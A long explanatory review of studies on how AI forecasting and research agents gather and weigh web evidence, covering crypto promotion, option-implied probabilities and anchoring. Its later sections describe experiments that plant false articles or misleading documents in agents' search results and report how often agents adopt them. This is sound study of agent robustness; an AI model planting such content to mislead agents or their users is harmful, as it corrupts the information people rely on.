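Precision covers only the sources an agent used. Recall is the share of the reference set an agent found. Suppose the reference set for the hantavirus question contains four items: two news reports, the WHO's case counts and the Polymarket page. One agent opens only the two news reports, so its recall is 50%. Another opens all four items and four irrelevant pages, so its recall is 100%.

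| Agent | Relevant pages opened | All pages opened | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens two news reports | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Opens everything relevant and four other pages | 4 | 8 | 50% | 100% |

The first agent has perfect precision, but it has not seen the official figures or the market price. Its recall is only 50% because it missed half of the useful sources.

Chi and colleagues report precision because an agent can use only a limited number of articles, while the reference set is meant to be exhaustive. Each timeline needs at least 20 supporting articles, so an agent that reads ten could not get above 50% recall however well it chose. That is a fair reason, but precision does not measure the most important search failure, which is missing useful sources. Ordinary recall would only partly measure it, because it counts every source equally. An agent that opened only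 the Polymarket page would have a recall of 25%, half that of the agent with two news reports, but might well make the better forecast.

A more useful measure would count the facts that matter most. *Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, comes close to this. It compares the written explanations of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a small sample of 32 questions. An AI judge matched the facts in the two explanations and marked a fact as decisive if it would by itself take a forecaster most of the way to the answer. Of the decisive facts, 23.7% (95% interval 17.1 to 30.7%) appeared only in Opus 5's explanations and 7.5% (4.2 to 11.4%) only in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

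GPT-5.6 Sol left out almost a quarter of the decisive facts that at least one of the agents reported. The true share it missed could be higher, because the comparison cannot count facts that both agents missed, or lower, because an agent may have read a fact without mentioning it.

Different runs of the same agent also find different things. When FutureSearch held the research fixed and repeated only the final forecasting step, it got 22 to 29% of the variance that it saw when it repeated the whole process. The remaining three quarters or so came from the web research. Some facts are so hard to find that a single run will usually miss them. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a certain court order, the chance that at least one of 14 runs finds it is

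1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The company therefore pooled 52,000 findings from thousands of earlier forecasts and showed its agents the ones relevant to each question. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved by 0.0166 and Opus 5's by 0.0022. Opus 5 may have gained less because it had already found more of the relevant information.

### Separating research from judgement

An agent may forecast poorly because it read the wrong pages or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, using a benchmark called Bench to the Future 2. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year, with an average of about 10,100 saved web pages for each. Agents search the saved pages instead of the live web, so they cannot find the outcome, and researchers can repeat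 a run under the same conditions.

A typical agent in this benchmark sees 50 to 300 search extracts and reads 5 to 20 pages in full, so it judges most pages from a few lines of text. This can lead to mistakes even on questions about the past. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used agents to determine how the original 1,499 questions had turned out. They noticed that Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept Google's extracts without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. The Gemini agents alone would have declared no questions unanswerable, although a human expert found three such questions in a sample of 100.

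To isolate judgement, Liptay and colleagues gave four models research summaries that earlier agents had compiled from the live web, and did not let the models search for themselves. They compared these models' Brier scores with those of agents that did their own research.

| Model | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
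| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research but lost that lead when it had to rely on someone else's summary, so its advantage seems to come largely from what it searched for and read. Each of the other three models had scores that differed by no more than 0.005 between the two conditions, so their own research was apparently about as useful to them as the summary. Grok's first score covers only 1,300 of the questions because technical failures removed the rest.

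This comparison does not fully separate research from judgement. A summary leaves out wording and context that an agent would see on the original page, and an agent that searches gets many more steps to reason in. A longer prompt with forecasting advice also improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, slightly better than Opus 4.6 with its own research. Better judgement can therefore make up for a lot of missing research, at least among models of this generation, which newer ones have since replaced.

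The researchers also had expert forecasters read Opus 4.6's traces for 130 questions on which it had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a stronger system the researchers had built. The experts considered most of these forecasts high quality but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24.

In one case the agent failed to search for an event that made the outcome more likely. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse before the end of 2025. The agent ran 17 searches, mostly for bill numbers and procedural status, found a long record of postponed votes, and gave a probability of 30%. None of its queries mentioned climate or COP30, the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill, and the house approved it 12 days before the summit opened.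 The stronger system had recognized that the summit could prompt the house to approve the bill, and gave a probability of 70%.

In a second run, the same agent used a broader query and found the summit, which its searches in the first run had missed. But it gave the summit too little weight and still forecast only 35%.

### A true quotation, taken at its word

A case from Nigeria shows how a forecast can go wrong even when every source is respectable. The question was whether the Academic Staff Union of Universities would begin a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, two days too early to count, so the answer would be yes only if it began another strike in that period.

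The Opus 4.6 agent ran ten searches and opened seven pages, six of them from news outlets that the question's rules listed as reputable. It wrongly concluded that the warning strike had already settled the question, then noticed the start date and corrected itself. It also found a quotation from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, saying that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent treated this as important evidence of a planned escalation and forecast 72%.

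At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent noted the planned meeting, but its final reasoning left out that the start of an indefinite strike depended on it. The agent also discounted negotiators' reports of progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22. On December 23 it signed an agreement with the government that included a 40% pay rise, and no further strike took place. The agent's 72% forecast had a squared error of about 0.52, compared with 0.09 for the stronger system's 30% forecast.

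Rating publishers would not have prevented this mistake, because the newspapers accurately reported what Piwuna said. But a union leader has good reason to make a strike sound inevitable during negotiations, so his words were better evidence of the union's bargaining position than of what it would do. Forecasters therefore need to consider a speaker's incentives as well as a publisher's reliability.

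The agent's searches probably strengthened the impression. Seven of its ten queries contained the word "indefinite". It never searched for how earlier warning strikes had ended, although it cited the union's record of escalation in its final answer.

The outcome alone does not prove the forecast wrong. The case is informative because the trace shows that the agent recorded a relevant condition in its notes but left it out of its conclusion. In a second run, the agent made the same error and forecast 75%. But the researchers chose this question from among the agent's worst results, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

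A larger set of traces suggests that authoritative sources can mislead models in a similar way. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, had models forecast the movement of Polymarket prices on questions about the war in Ukraine. The researchers gave the models a price chart, English-language news, a map of the front and traders' comments instead of having them search. They then checked which sources three of the models cited in 2,130 forecasts of the price a week later.

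The models cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that publishes detailed assessments of the fighting, in about half of the forecasts. They predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.9% of the time when they cited it and 61.8% when they did not. Forecasts that cited statements by Russian officials were correct more often than those that did not (61.9% compared with 51.9%).

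Khandoga and colleagues suggest that the models discounted Russian statements, often introducing them with "Russia claims", but took the institute's careful accounts of offensives as signs that towns were about to fall. They also warn that the figures are correlations. Models may have cited the institute more often on contested questions, which are harder to forecast.

A more persuasive comparison varied the evidence the models received. They overestimated the later market price of Russian territorial gains by an average of 2.0 percentage points when given only the market's description and recent prices, and by 3.4 points when given the full English-language material. When that material moved a forecast towards a Russian capture, the move was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. Whichever source the models cited, their forecasts were on average less accurate than assuming the price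 would not change.

### When the evidence is better than the answer

An agent can also retrieve good evidence and fail to combine it into the right answer. *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions about research trends, such as whether a topic's share of the papers in its field had risen or fallen between the last two half-years. Agents could run up to 20 keyword searches over an archive of 356,357 scientific papers. The researchers then counted the papers each agent still had in view at the end, worked out the answer those papers implied, and compared it with the answer from the whole archive.

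| Model | Correct answer implied by the retrieved papers (%) | Correct answer given by the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 76.2 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8 | 64.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.5 | 56.2 |

All four models would have done better by counting the papers in front of them. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the four, came closest to matching that method, falling short by 4.4 points. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to choose which of several topics had gained most.

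The comparison somewhat favours the count, because the count uses the same topic labels as the correct answer. The agents could not see those labels and had to judge each paper's topic from its title and abstract. A language model had assigned the labels, and in a check of 100 papers its choices overlapped with one researcher's on 78 and with another's on 63. Some of the gap may therefore come from reasonable disagreement about topics rather than a failure to use the evidence.

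These questions concern changes that had already happened. Wu and colleagues also asked the agents to predict changes over the next six months, and searching hardly helped with those predictions. Search raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on past changes from 52.3% to 72.6%, but the model's accuracy on future changes went from 53.1% to 52.7%, slightly better than a coin toss.

The agents adapted their research to the task, concentrating more on recent papers when forecasting. Replacing this research with what the same agent had gathered for the question about the past made the forecasts of three of the four models worse. So the agents could, to some extent, choose evidence that suits a forecast. They still could not predict the change from that evidence, perhaps because titles and abstracts contain little information about what researchers will publish next.

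## Do agents trust crypto-market commentary too much?

Some people write about cryptocurrencies to raise the price of something they own, a motive that is rare in scientific abstracts. An agent with a crypto question therefore has to read pages whose writers may profit if readers believe them. Several groups of researchers have tested agents on such questions and report that the agents rely on poor sources. There is fairly good evidence that agents consult those sources, but the evidence that they trust them too much is thinner, and very little of it comes from forecasts.

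### Why crypto information is unreliable

The owner of a token (a unit of a cryptocurrency) gains if others buy it and push up the price. In a pump-and-dump, a common fraud, someone buys a little-traded token, praises it on social media and sells to the people who respond. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, cite these campaigns as one reason to test agents on crypto. They also point out that many participants use pseudonyms, so bad behaviour doesn't damage their reputations. A promoter whose predictions keep failing can drop the account and open another, which leaves forecasters without a track record, the most useful evidence about a source.

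Websites that publish price predictions have a milder conflict of interest. A site funded by advertising earns money from visits whether or not its predictions come true, so a headline that matches a popular search can be worth more than an accurate forecast. For example, in the Coinspeaker article *Claude AI Predicts BTC Path After the Monday Dump Warning*, Francis (2026) asks whether $87,000 is the level Bitcoin must break through, but gives no probability in the headline or summary. The site's menu has sections for press releases and token sales, and guides to buying tokens such as Bitcoin Hyper and Maxi Doge, though this does not show that anyone paid for the article. The headline also credits the prediction to Claude, which an agent running on Claude could mistake for independent evidence.

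Crypto also has unusually good data. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, publicly records every transfer, so anyone can check how much of a token changed hands on a given day. But reading the ledger takes specialised tools, such as Etherscan for individual transactions or DefiLlama for totals across crypto services. An ordinary web search may return only articles about these figures, and the figures can change within hours, so an honest page from last week may be as misleading as a promoter's. *CryptoBench* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that useful facts about a project are often mixed with conflicting stories on X, Telegram and developers' forums.

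Like other primary data, the ledger contains no probabilities, so an agent could be excellent at finding blockchain data and still choose poorly among price forecasts.

### How agents did on CAIA

Dai and colleagues built the benchmark CAIA (Crypto AI Agent Benchmark) from more than 10,000 questions asked by over 3,000 crypto users. Language models discarded the vague and trivial questions, and 92 specialists graded the rest. The researchers kept 178 tasks, each tied to a particular time and with an answer they could reproduce using the tools provided. Of these, 77 are about blockchain transactions, 49 are about evaluating projects and 23 are about a token's supply and incentives. The others cover trends, general knowledge and mixtures of topics.

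Seventeen models attempted every task five times, and each model's most common answer counted. Without tools, the models got 12% to 28% of the tasks right. With 23 tools, including web search, blockchain analytics, market data and a program for running code, the median model got 47%. GPT-5 did best with 67.4%, followed by GPT-OSS 120B with 62.9% and Grok 4 Fast with 61.2%. DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse with tools than without them.

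Using the same tools, 16 people from university blockchain clubs and young blockchain companies averaged 80% on a tenth of the benchmark, or about 18 tasks. Dai and colleagues treat them as junior analysts. The gap between these analysts and GPT-5 amounts to two or three tasks. The paper does not report GPT-5's score on those same tasks, so a slightly easier sample could account for much of the difference. An easier sample is less likely to explain the median model's 33-point deficit.

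The researchers also counted which tools the agents used.

| Tool | Calls | Share of all calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | 11,626 | 49.6 |
| Specialised blockchain tools | 8,351 | 35.6 |
| Opening a web address | 1,743 | 7.4 |
| Twitter search | 1,388 | 5.9 |
| Running code | 355 | 1.5 |

Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of the calls. Dai and colleagues call this a "tool selection catastrophe", because a search can return manipulated posts while the blockchain holds the correct figure. They conclude that agents prefer unreliable sources to authoritative ones and lack scepticism.

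### The token-launch question

One task supports that conclusion better than the totals do. Agents had to find how many tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create one. All 17 models got the answer wrong, although a single request to DefiLlama, a tool they had documentation for, would have returned the number.

Dai and colleagues describe the same sequence across models. An agent's first web search returned outdated blog posts written to rank high in search results. The agent then searched for the specific month and found speculation on social media. Next it tried Twitter, found what the researchers call coordinated misinformation, and put together an answer from this material. No agent tried DefiLlama or any other blockchain tool.

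The agents did not seek the better source, although they had access to it, and they accepted poor sources once the search had gone badly. The second failure is what Dai and colleagues mean by over-trust. But the agents never saw the correct figure, so the case does not show that they would have believed a blog post over DefiLlama. CAIA also gives no credit for caution, so an agent that rejected every page and said it had found no reliable figure would have failed the task too.

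### Does heavy searching mean too much trust?

The number of searches is a weak guide to which sources an agent believed. An agent might search the web three times to find a token's official blockchain address, then make two blockchain queries with that address and take its answer from the second. Searches would account for 60% of its calls but supply only the address. Another agent might make nine blockchain queries and only one search, or 10% of its calls, yet copy its answer from a promoter's post. The totals also combine all 17 models, so they do not show whether the more accurate models searched less.

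There is also no correct share to compare with 55.5%. Dai and colleagues give the tool calls that solve each task, but they don't work out what mix of calls a good analyst would make across the benchmark. Their results suggest that the mix should include plenty of searching. Tools greatly improved accuracy on project evaluation, token economics and the mixed tasks, which together make up 86 of the 178 tasks, and the paper attributes these gains largely to ordinary web search. Dai and colleagues say the models were lucky, because manipulators have less to gain from lying about obscure subjects. The models may also have been right to search, since a project's own documentation is on the web.

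The results for Twitter are more suggestive. Agents answered correctly 40.7% of the time when they combined Twitter search with other tools and 6.6% of the time when they used it alone. Agents that relied on Twitter alone may have believed too much of what they read there. They may also have turned to it on questions where they had no better idea, and would have scored poorly on those anyway.

The larger difficulty is that CAIA's tasks have answers that someone could already look up. If an agent takes a launch count from an old blog, it makes a factual error that a better source would correct. CAIA does not test how far an agent moves a probability after reading a price target on the same blog.

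The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, since three of the four work for Surf AI, which sells a crypto assistant. Garcia (2025) reported in Fortune that Surf had raised $15 million, and quoted the company's argument that ChatGPT is a good generalist but does not know the crypto industry well enough. A benchmark on which general models fail helps to sell that product. This is a reason to give more weight to the measurements than to words such as "catastrophe". It doesn't make the scores wrong, and Dai and colleagues have released the tasks so that others can repeat the test.

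A later benchmark, *LATTICE* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2026), did include Surf, but it cannot show whether specialised assistants choose better sources. *LATTICE* tested six crypto assistants on 1,200 queries and used language models to grade the replies for qualities such as clarity and the handling of uncertainty. The graders saw only the query, its category and the final reply, with no outside data to check it against, so a fluent reply that drew on a promoter's page could score well.

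### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those in CAIA, which date from 2025 or earlier. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 198 questions from users of a crypto assistant. The agents had web search and market-data services, and a language model labelled the faults in each reply.

| Model | Stale or undated information (% of replies) | Unresolved conflict between sources (%) | Overconfident prediction (%) |
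|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 235B | 17.2 | 9.6 | 1.0 |

These rates are much lower than CAIA's language suggests. GPT-OSS 120B, which Dai and colleagues also tested, left a conflict between sources unresolved in about one in 13 replies. But the labelling model agreed with human annotators 93.45% of the time, so its error rate could be as high as many of the rates in the table.

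Eswaran and colleagues also checked whether the agents had made anything up. Only 1.55% of GPT-5.2's factual claims had no support in the material it had retrieved. But the check compares claims with the retrieved pages and doesn't assess whether those pages are reliable. An agent that believed everything it read could still get a perfect score, because a price target copied accurately from a promotional page counts as supported.

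The individual faults the researchers describe are closer to misplaced trust. Asked which altcoins (cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin) were beating Bitcoin that day, one agent used old price changes from a web search, although current market data gave materially different values. Another listed influencers who were promoting new tokens but did not warn that they might have undisclosed deals. A third gave precise price forecasts with no indication of uncertainty. The researchers tried three changes to the prompts, one of which told agents to put market data ahead of search results. The stronger models gave deeper and more relevant answers, while the weaker ones got worse on several measures. The effect of ranking the sources can't be separated from the effects of the other two changes.

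### Tests that involve predictions

Guo and colleagues tested ten models in October and November 2025. Some of the questions were about the future, such as which three crypto assets would see the most forced selling in the next 24 hours. The models run as agents could search and read the web. Grok-4 did best among them, with 42.3% of the available points on simple look-up questions and 18.6% on complex predictions. GPT-5 scored 35.6% and 6.2%.

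The low prediction scores do not show that the agents have poor judgement. Even an ideal forecaster would often fail to name the right three assets, and the study reports no score for experts or for a simple rule such as repeating yesterday's answer. Guo and colleagues say that agents often chose outdated articles over live dashboards, but they give no count. They also found that agents could not read many dashboards, because the pages were too complex and changed as the agent used them. An agent may therefore have judged the two sources correctly and settled for the article only because it could not read the dashboard.

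The closest test of how models respond to price targets in the news comes from the stock market. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) asked four models 150 forecasting questions, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered no, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and had few trading days left. After reading extracts that described record highs and strategists who had raised their targets to 6,100, it incorrectly answered yes.

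The model seems to have treated a target as a forecast for that particular day. Strategists usually set targets for the end of a year, so a target of 6,100 is little help in forecasting one Friday in June. But this is only one wrong answer, and other optimistic news in the extracts may have contributed to it. Even if commentary misled the model here, reading the news helped on average across the 25 finance questions. It improved the Brier scores of three models (GPT-5's went from 0.26 to 0.23) and left the fourth unchanged.

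Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give an agent the same crypto price questions with and without promotional pages and compare its probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* includes crypto questions from Polymarket that four Claude models answered without searching. They had Brier scores of 0.164 to 0.176 on these questions, slightly better than their scores over all subjects. A researcher could add price-prediction pages to the same questions and see whether the scores got worse.

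*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) manipulated crypto prices instead of commentary. Twelve models traded on historical price data, first unaltered and then with random noise, false breakouts or signals designed to fool common trading rules. Seven models scored between about 32 and 34 out of 100 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded or simply bought and held. An agent that is unaffected by misleading information therefore doesn't necessarily have good judgement, since it may be ignoring useful information as well. Gemma3-27B reacted most, falling from 62.7 on unaltered data to 34.2 with noise, though it scored 55.2 when the signals were deliberately false. The crypto section had only six tasks, and each model ran once.

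### A better source for an Ether question

For many crypto price questions, an agent can do better than look for a more trustworthy commentator. Suppose Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, costs $3,700 and the question is whether it will be above $4,000 in seven days. A news headline reports an analyst's target of $4,000 but gives no date or probability, so it does not answer the question even if the analyst is honest and skilled.

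A standard model of price movements does. It needs an estimate of volatility, which measures how widely a price tends to vary, and here the figure is 70% a year. The model assumes that

- volatility stays constant and the price moves without sudden jumps;
- percentage changes, measured as logarithms, follow a normal distribution, which makes the price itself lognormal;
- the expected price in seven days is today's price, so there is no drift.

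Volatility grows with the square root of time. Crypto trades every day of the year, so the standard deviation over seven days is

s = 0.70 × √(7/365) ≈ 0.0969

or a little under 10%. The threshold is 8.1% above the current price, which in logarithms is ln(4,000/3,700) ≈ 0.0780. One small correction is necessary. A rise of a given size in logarithms adds more dollars than an equal fall removes, so the average logarithm has to drift down by s²/2 ≈ 0.0047 to keep the expected price constant. The probability of finishing above $4,000 is then

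P(finish above) = N((−0.0780 − 0.0047) / 0.0969) = N(−0.853) ≈ 0.197

where N(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The answer is about 0.20.

Many crypto questions ask instead whether the price will touch $4,000 at any time during the week. That is roughly twice as likely. Once the price has reached $4,000, it has about an even chance of finishing on either side, so for every path that touches the threshold and ends above it there is about one that touches it and falls back. With the correction for the downward drift in logarithms, the formula is

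P(touch) = N(−0.853) + (3,700/4,000) × N(−0.756) ≈ 0.1969 + 0.2080 = 0.4049

or about 0.40. The first term counts the paths that finish above $4,000 and the second counts those that touch it and finish below.

If a question's rules refer to Ether's closing price, a headline about Ether "hitting" $4,000 could lead an agent to estimate the chance that the price touches that level instead. That mistake alone could make its estimate wrong by a factor of two, even if it doesn't rely on any commentator's forecast.

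The result depends heavily on volatility.

| Annual volatility | Finishes above $4,000 | Touches $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Even if the analyst is right to be optimistic about Ether over the coming year, that has little bearing on whether it finishes above $4,000 next week. If Ether's expected price were rising at 50% a year, the chance would go from 0.20 to only 0.22.

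Ether would also have about an 87% chance of touching the analyst's $4,000 target at some point in the next year, assuming no drift and the same 70% volatility. A commentator with no skill could therefore publish the target without a date and probably claim success later.

The agent can infer volatility from option prices instead of guessing it. A call option gives its owner the right to buy Ether at a fixed price on a certain date. Suppose two calls expire in seven days, one with a fixed price of $3,950 that costs $55 and one with a fixed price of $4,050 that costs $35. Buying the first and selling the second costs $20. The pair returns $100 if Ether finishes above $4,050, nothing if it finishes below $3,950, and something in between otherwise. The $20 cost therefore implies a probability of about 0.20 that Ether finishes above $4,000. These example prices come from the model at 70% volatility,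 but with real quotes the agent could calculate the probability without the model.

The probability implied by option prices can differ from the true chance because some traders pay extra to protect themselves against a large move. Real crypto prices also jump, and a scheduled event such as a court ruling can make one week unlike another. Still, 0.20 is a reasonable starting point that the agent can adjust for specific news or compare with any available prediction-market price. In the FutureX study, GPT-4.1 sensibly named the options exchange Deribit in its research plan for an Ether question.

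If the correct probability is 0.20, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.16. An agent that lets the headline raise its forecast to 0.30 adds 0.01 to that score. An agent that takes the target as a sign that the event will probably happen, and forecasts 0.60, adds 0.16, which doubles the score.

An agent that finds the options page, the best available source, could still report a bad forecast if it gets delta wrong. Delta is one measure of how an option's value responds to changes in the market, and traders often use it as a rough probability of finishing above the fixed price. For the Ether example it is about 0.22, close to the model's 0.20. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, models scored between 80 and 93 out of 100 on working out an option position's possible profit and loss, but only 18 to 53 on measures like delta. The models had a pricing tool for these calculations, and the researchers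 suspect that they entered the wrong dates or volatilities, or misread the results.

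## Do agents give too much weight to the first page they find?

An agent that reads a headline with a $4,000 price target for Ether, and only later finds the option prices, may forecast too high even if it considers the option prices better evidence. This would be anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure or claim one sees. The first claim an agent reads on the web usually comes from the top search result, and promoters compete for that position.

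An agent might rely too much on the top result because it treats a high rank as a sign of quality, or because it reads that page first and lets it shape its later searches and how it interprets everything else it reads. The page may also be persuasive enough to mislead the agent at any rank. In that case the agent isn't anchoring, and moving the page down the list would not help.

An experimenter can separate the effect of order from that of persuasiveness by swapping two pages. Take the earlier example of a market price of 0.10 and a blog's forecast of 0.60. Suppose the agent gives the blog a weight of b on average, but d more when the blog comes first and d less when it comes second. Its forecasts are

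blog first: 0.10 + 0.50(b + d)

blog second: 0.10 + 0.50(b − d)

The gap between the forecasts is d, the effect of order. Their average is 0.10 + 0.50b, which depends only on how persuasive the agent finds the blog. If b is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the agent forecasts 0.35 with the blog first and 0.15 with it second. An experimenter who always put the blog first would see only the 0.35 and couldn't distinguish this agent from one that gave the blog half the weight in either order.

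### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured the effect of a single planted page, which is a false page that experimenters show an agent to see whether the agent believes it. They created four fictional worlds with their own laws, companies and news sites, so that models could not answer from memory. The worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 43% of the sites have low credibility by design. They dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

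Each search returned ten results, and agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Their instructions were to be sceptical and to compare sources. Six models attempted every question ten times with normal search and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search's results. The true articles remained available throughout.

One question is about the maximum penalty for using an unlicensed AI agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article calls that figure a common mistake, cites a review that does not exist and gives $8.7 million instead. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

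| Model | Correct with normal search (%) | Correct with the false article on top (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 72 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 65 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 86 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

GPT-5 hardly searched more when the false article contradicted the other sources, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question compared with 6.45 in normal search. The models' stated confidence also stayed high, so a user could not have used it to spot the wrong answers. Longer research did not always help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of regulations and still got the order wrong.

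The near-zero scores of the two smallest models are puzzling because o4-mini with web search was among the four best of 25 systems at forecasting in *FutureX*. Something about Shah and Ozgur's set-up may have suited it badly.

People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one world, they answered 98% correctly with normal search and 93% with the false article. However, they had the advantage of knowing that the world was fictional, and each person apparently answered the same question in both conditions, so they may have remembered the answer the second time. Shah and Ozgur use the human scores only to show that the questions were answerable.

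The experiment shows that one false article at the top of the first search can do great harm even when better evidence is a click away. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the article's position caused the harm, because they never placed it lower, and they call positional anchoring a hypothesis. The article answered the exact question and dismissed the true figure as an error, so it might have been just as convincing if it had appeared fifth.

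Shah and Ozgur also describe the top-rank result as a lower bound on vulnerability. But if rank matters, a false page probably does the most harm at the top, so the result is closer to an upper bound for a single page of this kind. The study also used factual questions and models from 2024 and 2025.

### Moving the page down the list

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran the missing comparison on newer models. They tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 tasks, running each agent with three different models. The agents encountered up to three misleading documents per task, all supporting the same false conclusion. They counted how often the final report endorsed that conclusion. No report did so when the documents were absent.

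The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion was 66.2% when the documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5% when they were placed by relevance, and 64.5% when they were at the back. Each figure comes from about 600 reports, so chance alone could produce a difference of roughly five points. Rank may have had a small effect, but most of the harm in this test did not depend on it.

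The comparison covers only positions within the list the agent receives. Rank can still matter a great deal before that, because the agent will probably never see a page that the search engine ranks 50th.

The appearance of the documents mattered more than their rank. Reports endorsed the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents looked like research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social-media posts. Among documents formatted as papers, the rate was 61.0% for those attributed to prestigious institutions and 46.2% for those attributed to obscure ones. An agent influenced in this way could prefer a worthless forecast formatted as a research paper to a bare market price.

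Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also found no significant effect of rank in Gemini 3 Flash, the only model they tested for it. The number of sources that appeared to agree had a large effect. The agent recommended a falsely promoted product in 39% of cases when one planted source supported it, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference.

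Zhu and colleagues found that the number of misleading documents had a weaker effect. In their open-source agents, the rate rose only from 54.7% with one misleading document to 61.0% with three. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, it rose more, from 27% to 54%. Gemini models may therefore be more sensitive to apparent agreement among documents, though the two studies used different tasks.

Models also differ widely in how often they endorse a planted claim. Among the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed it in 0% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, the lowest and highest rates. GPT-5's sharp drop in performance in the fictional worlds is therefore a poor guide to how some newer models would do. But this doesn't show that models have improved, because recommending a product is a different task from finding a fact.

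Other experiments give the model documents directly instead of having it search. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. Accuracy generally varied less with position when models reasoned at length before answering. This experiment tests whether a model can find the useful document, which is easier than deciding between documents that disagree.

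*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) compares reordering evidence with replacing it. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had to choose between a remote-first and a hybrid work policy. Selecting evidence that favoured office work changed 34 of its 50 decisions, while reordering the same evidence had no significant effect. Another small model, Gemma 4, chose the hybrid policy every time.

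*What Gets Cited* (2026) found that models given two sources almost always cited them in the order they were listed. But an agent can cite a page first without giving it more weight, so citation order is weak evidence of anchoring.

### When order decides between two names

One recent experiment found that the order of search results had large effects. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about fictional facts, such as who directed a symposium in 2003. The first search always returned the same three short documents: one naming the right person, one naming a wrong person, and one irrelevant. Xiao and Yu changed only which name came first.

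Putting the wrong name first clearly increased the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses from the tenth, Claude Fable 5, were missing to tell whether the order had an effect.

| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong name came first (points) | Opened a document with the right name when the wrong one came first (%) | Declined to choose, both orders (%) |
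|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 91 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 97 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 29 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 96 | 89 |

When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full at the start, the effect of order disappeared in every model except Qwen3-Next.

The limit on tool calls probably explains much of this contrast. Each fictional world had three documents with the right name and two with the wrong one, but an agent could make only three calls. If it searched once and opened the two relevant results, it had no calls left and had seen one document on each side. That evidence favoured neither name, so it was sensible to decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89% of its runs. An agent that chose anyway had little to go on except the order of the documents. An agent with all five documents in view could see that one name had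 more support.

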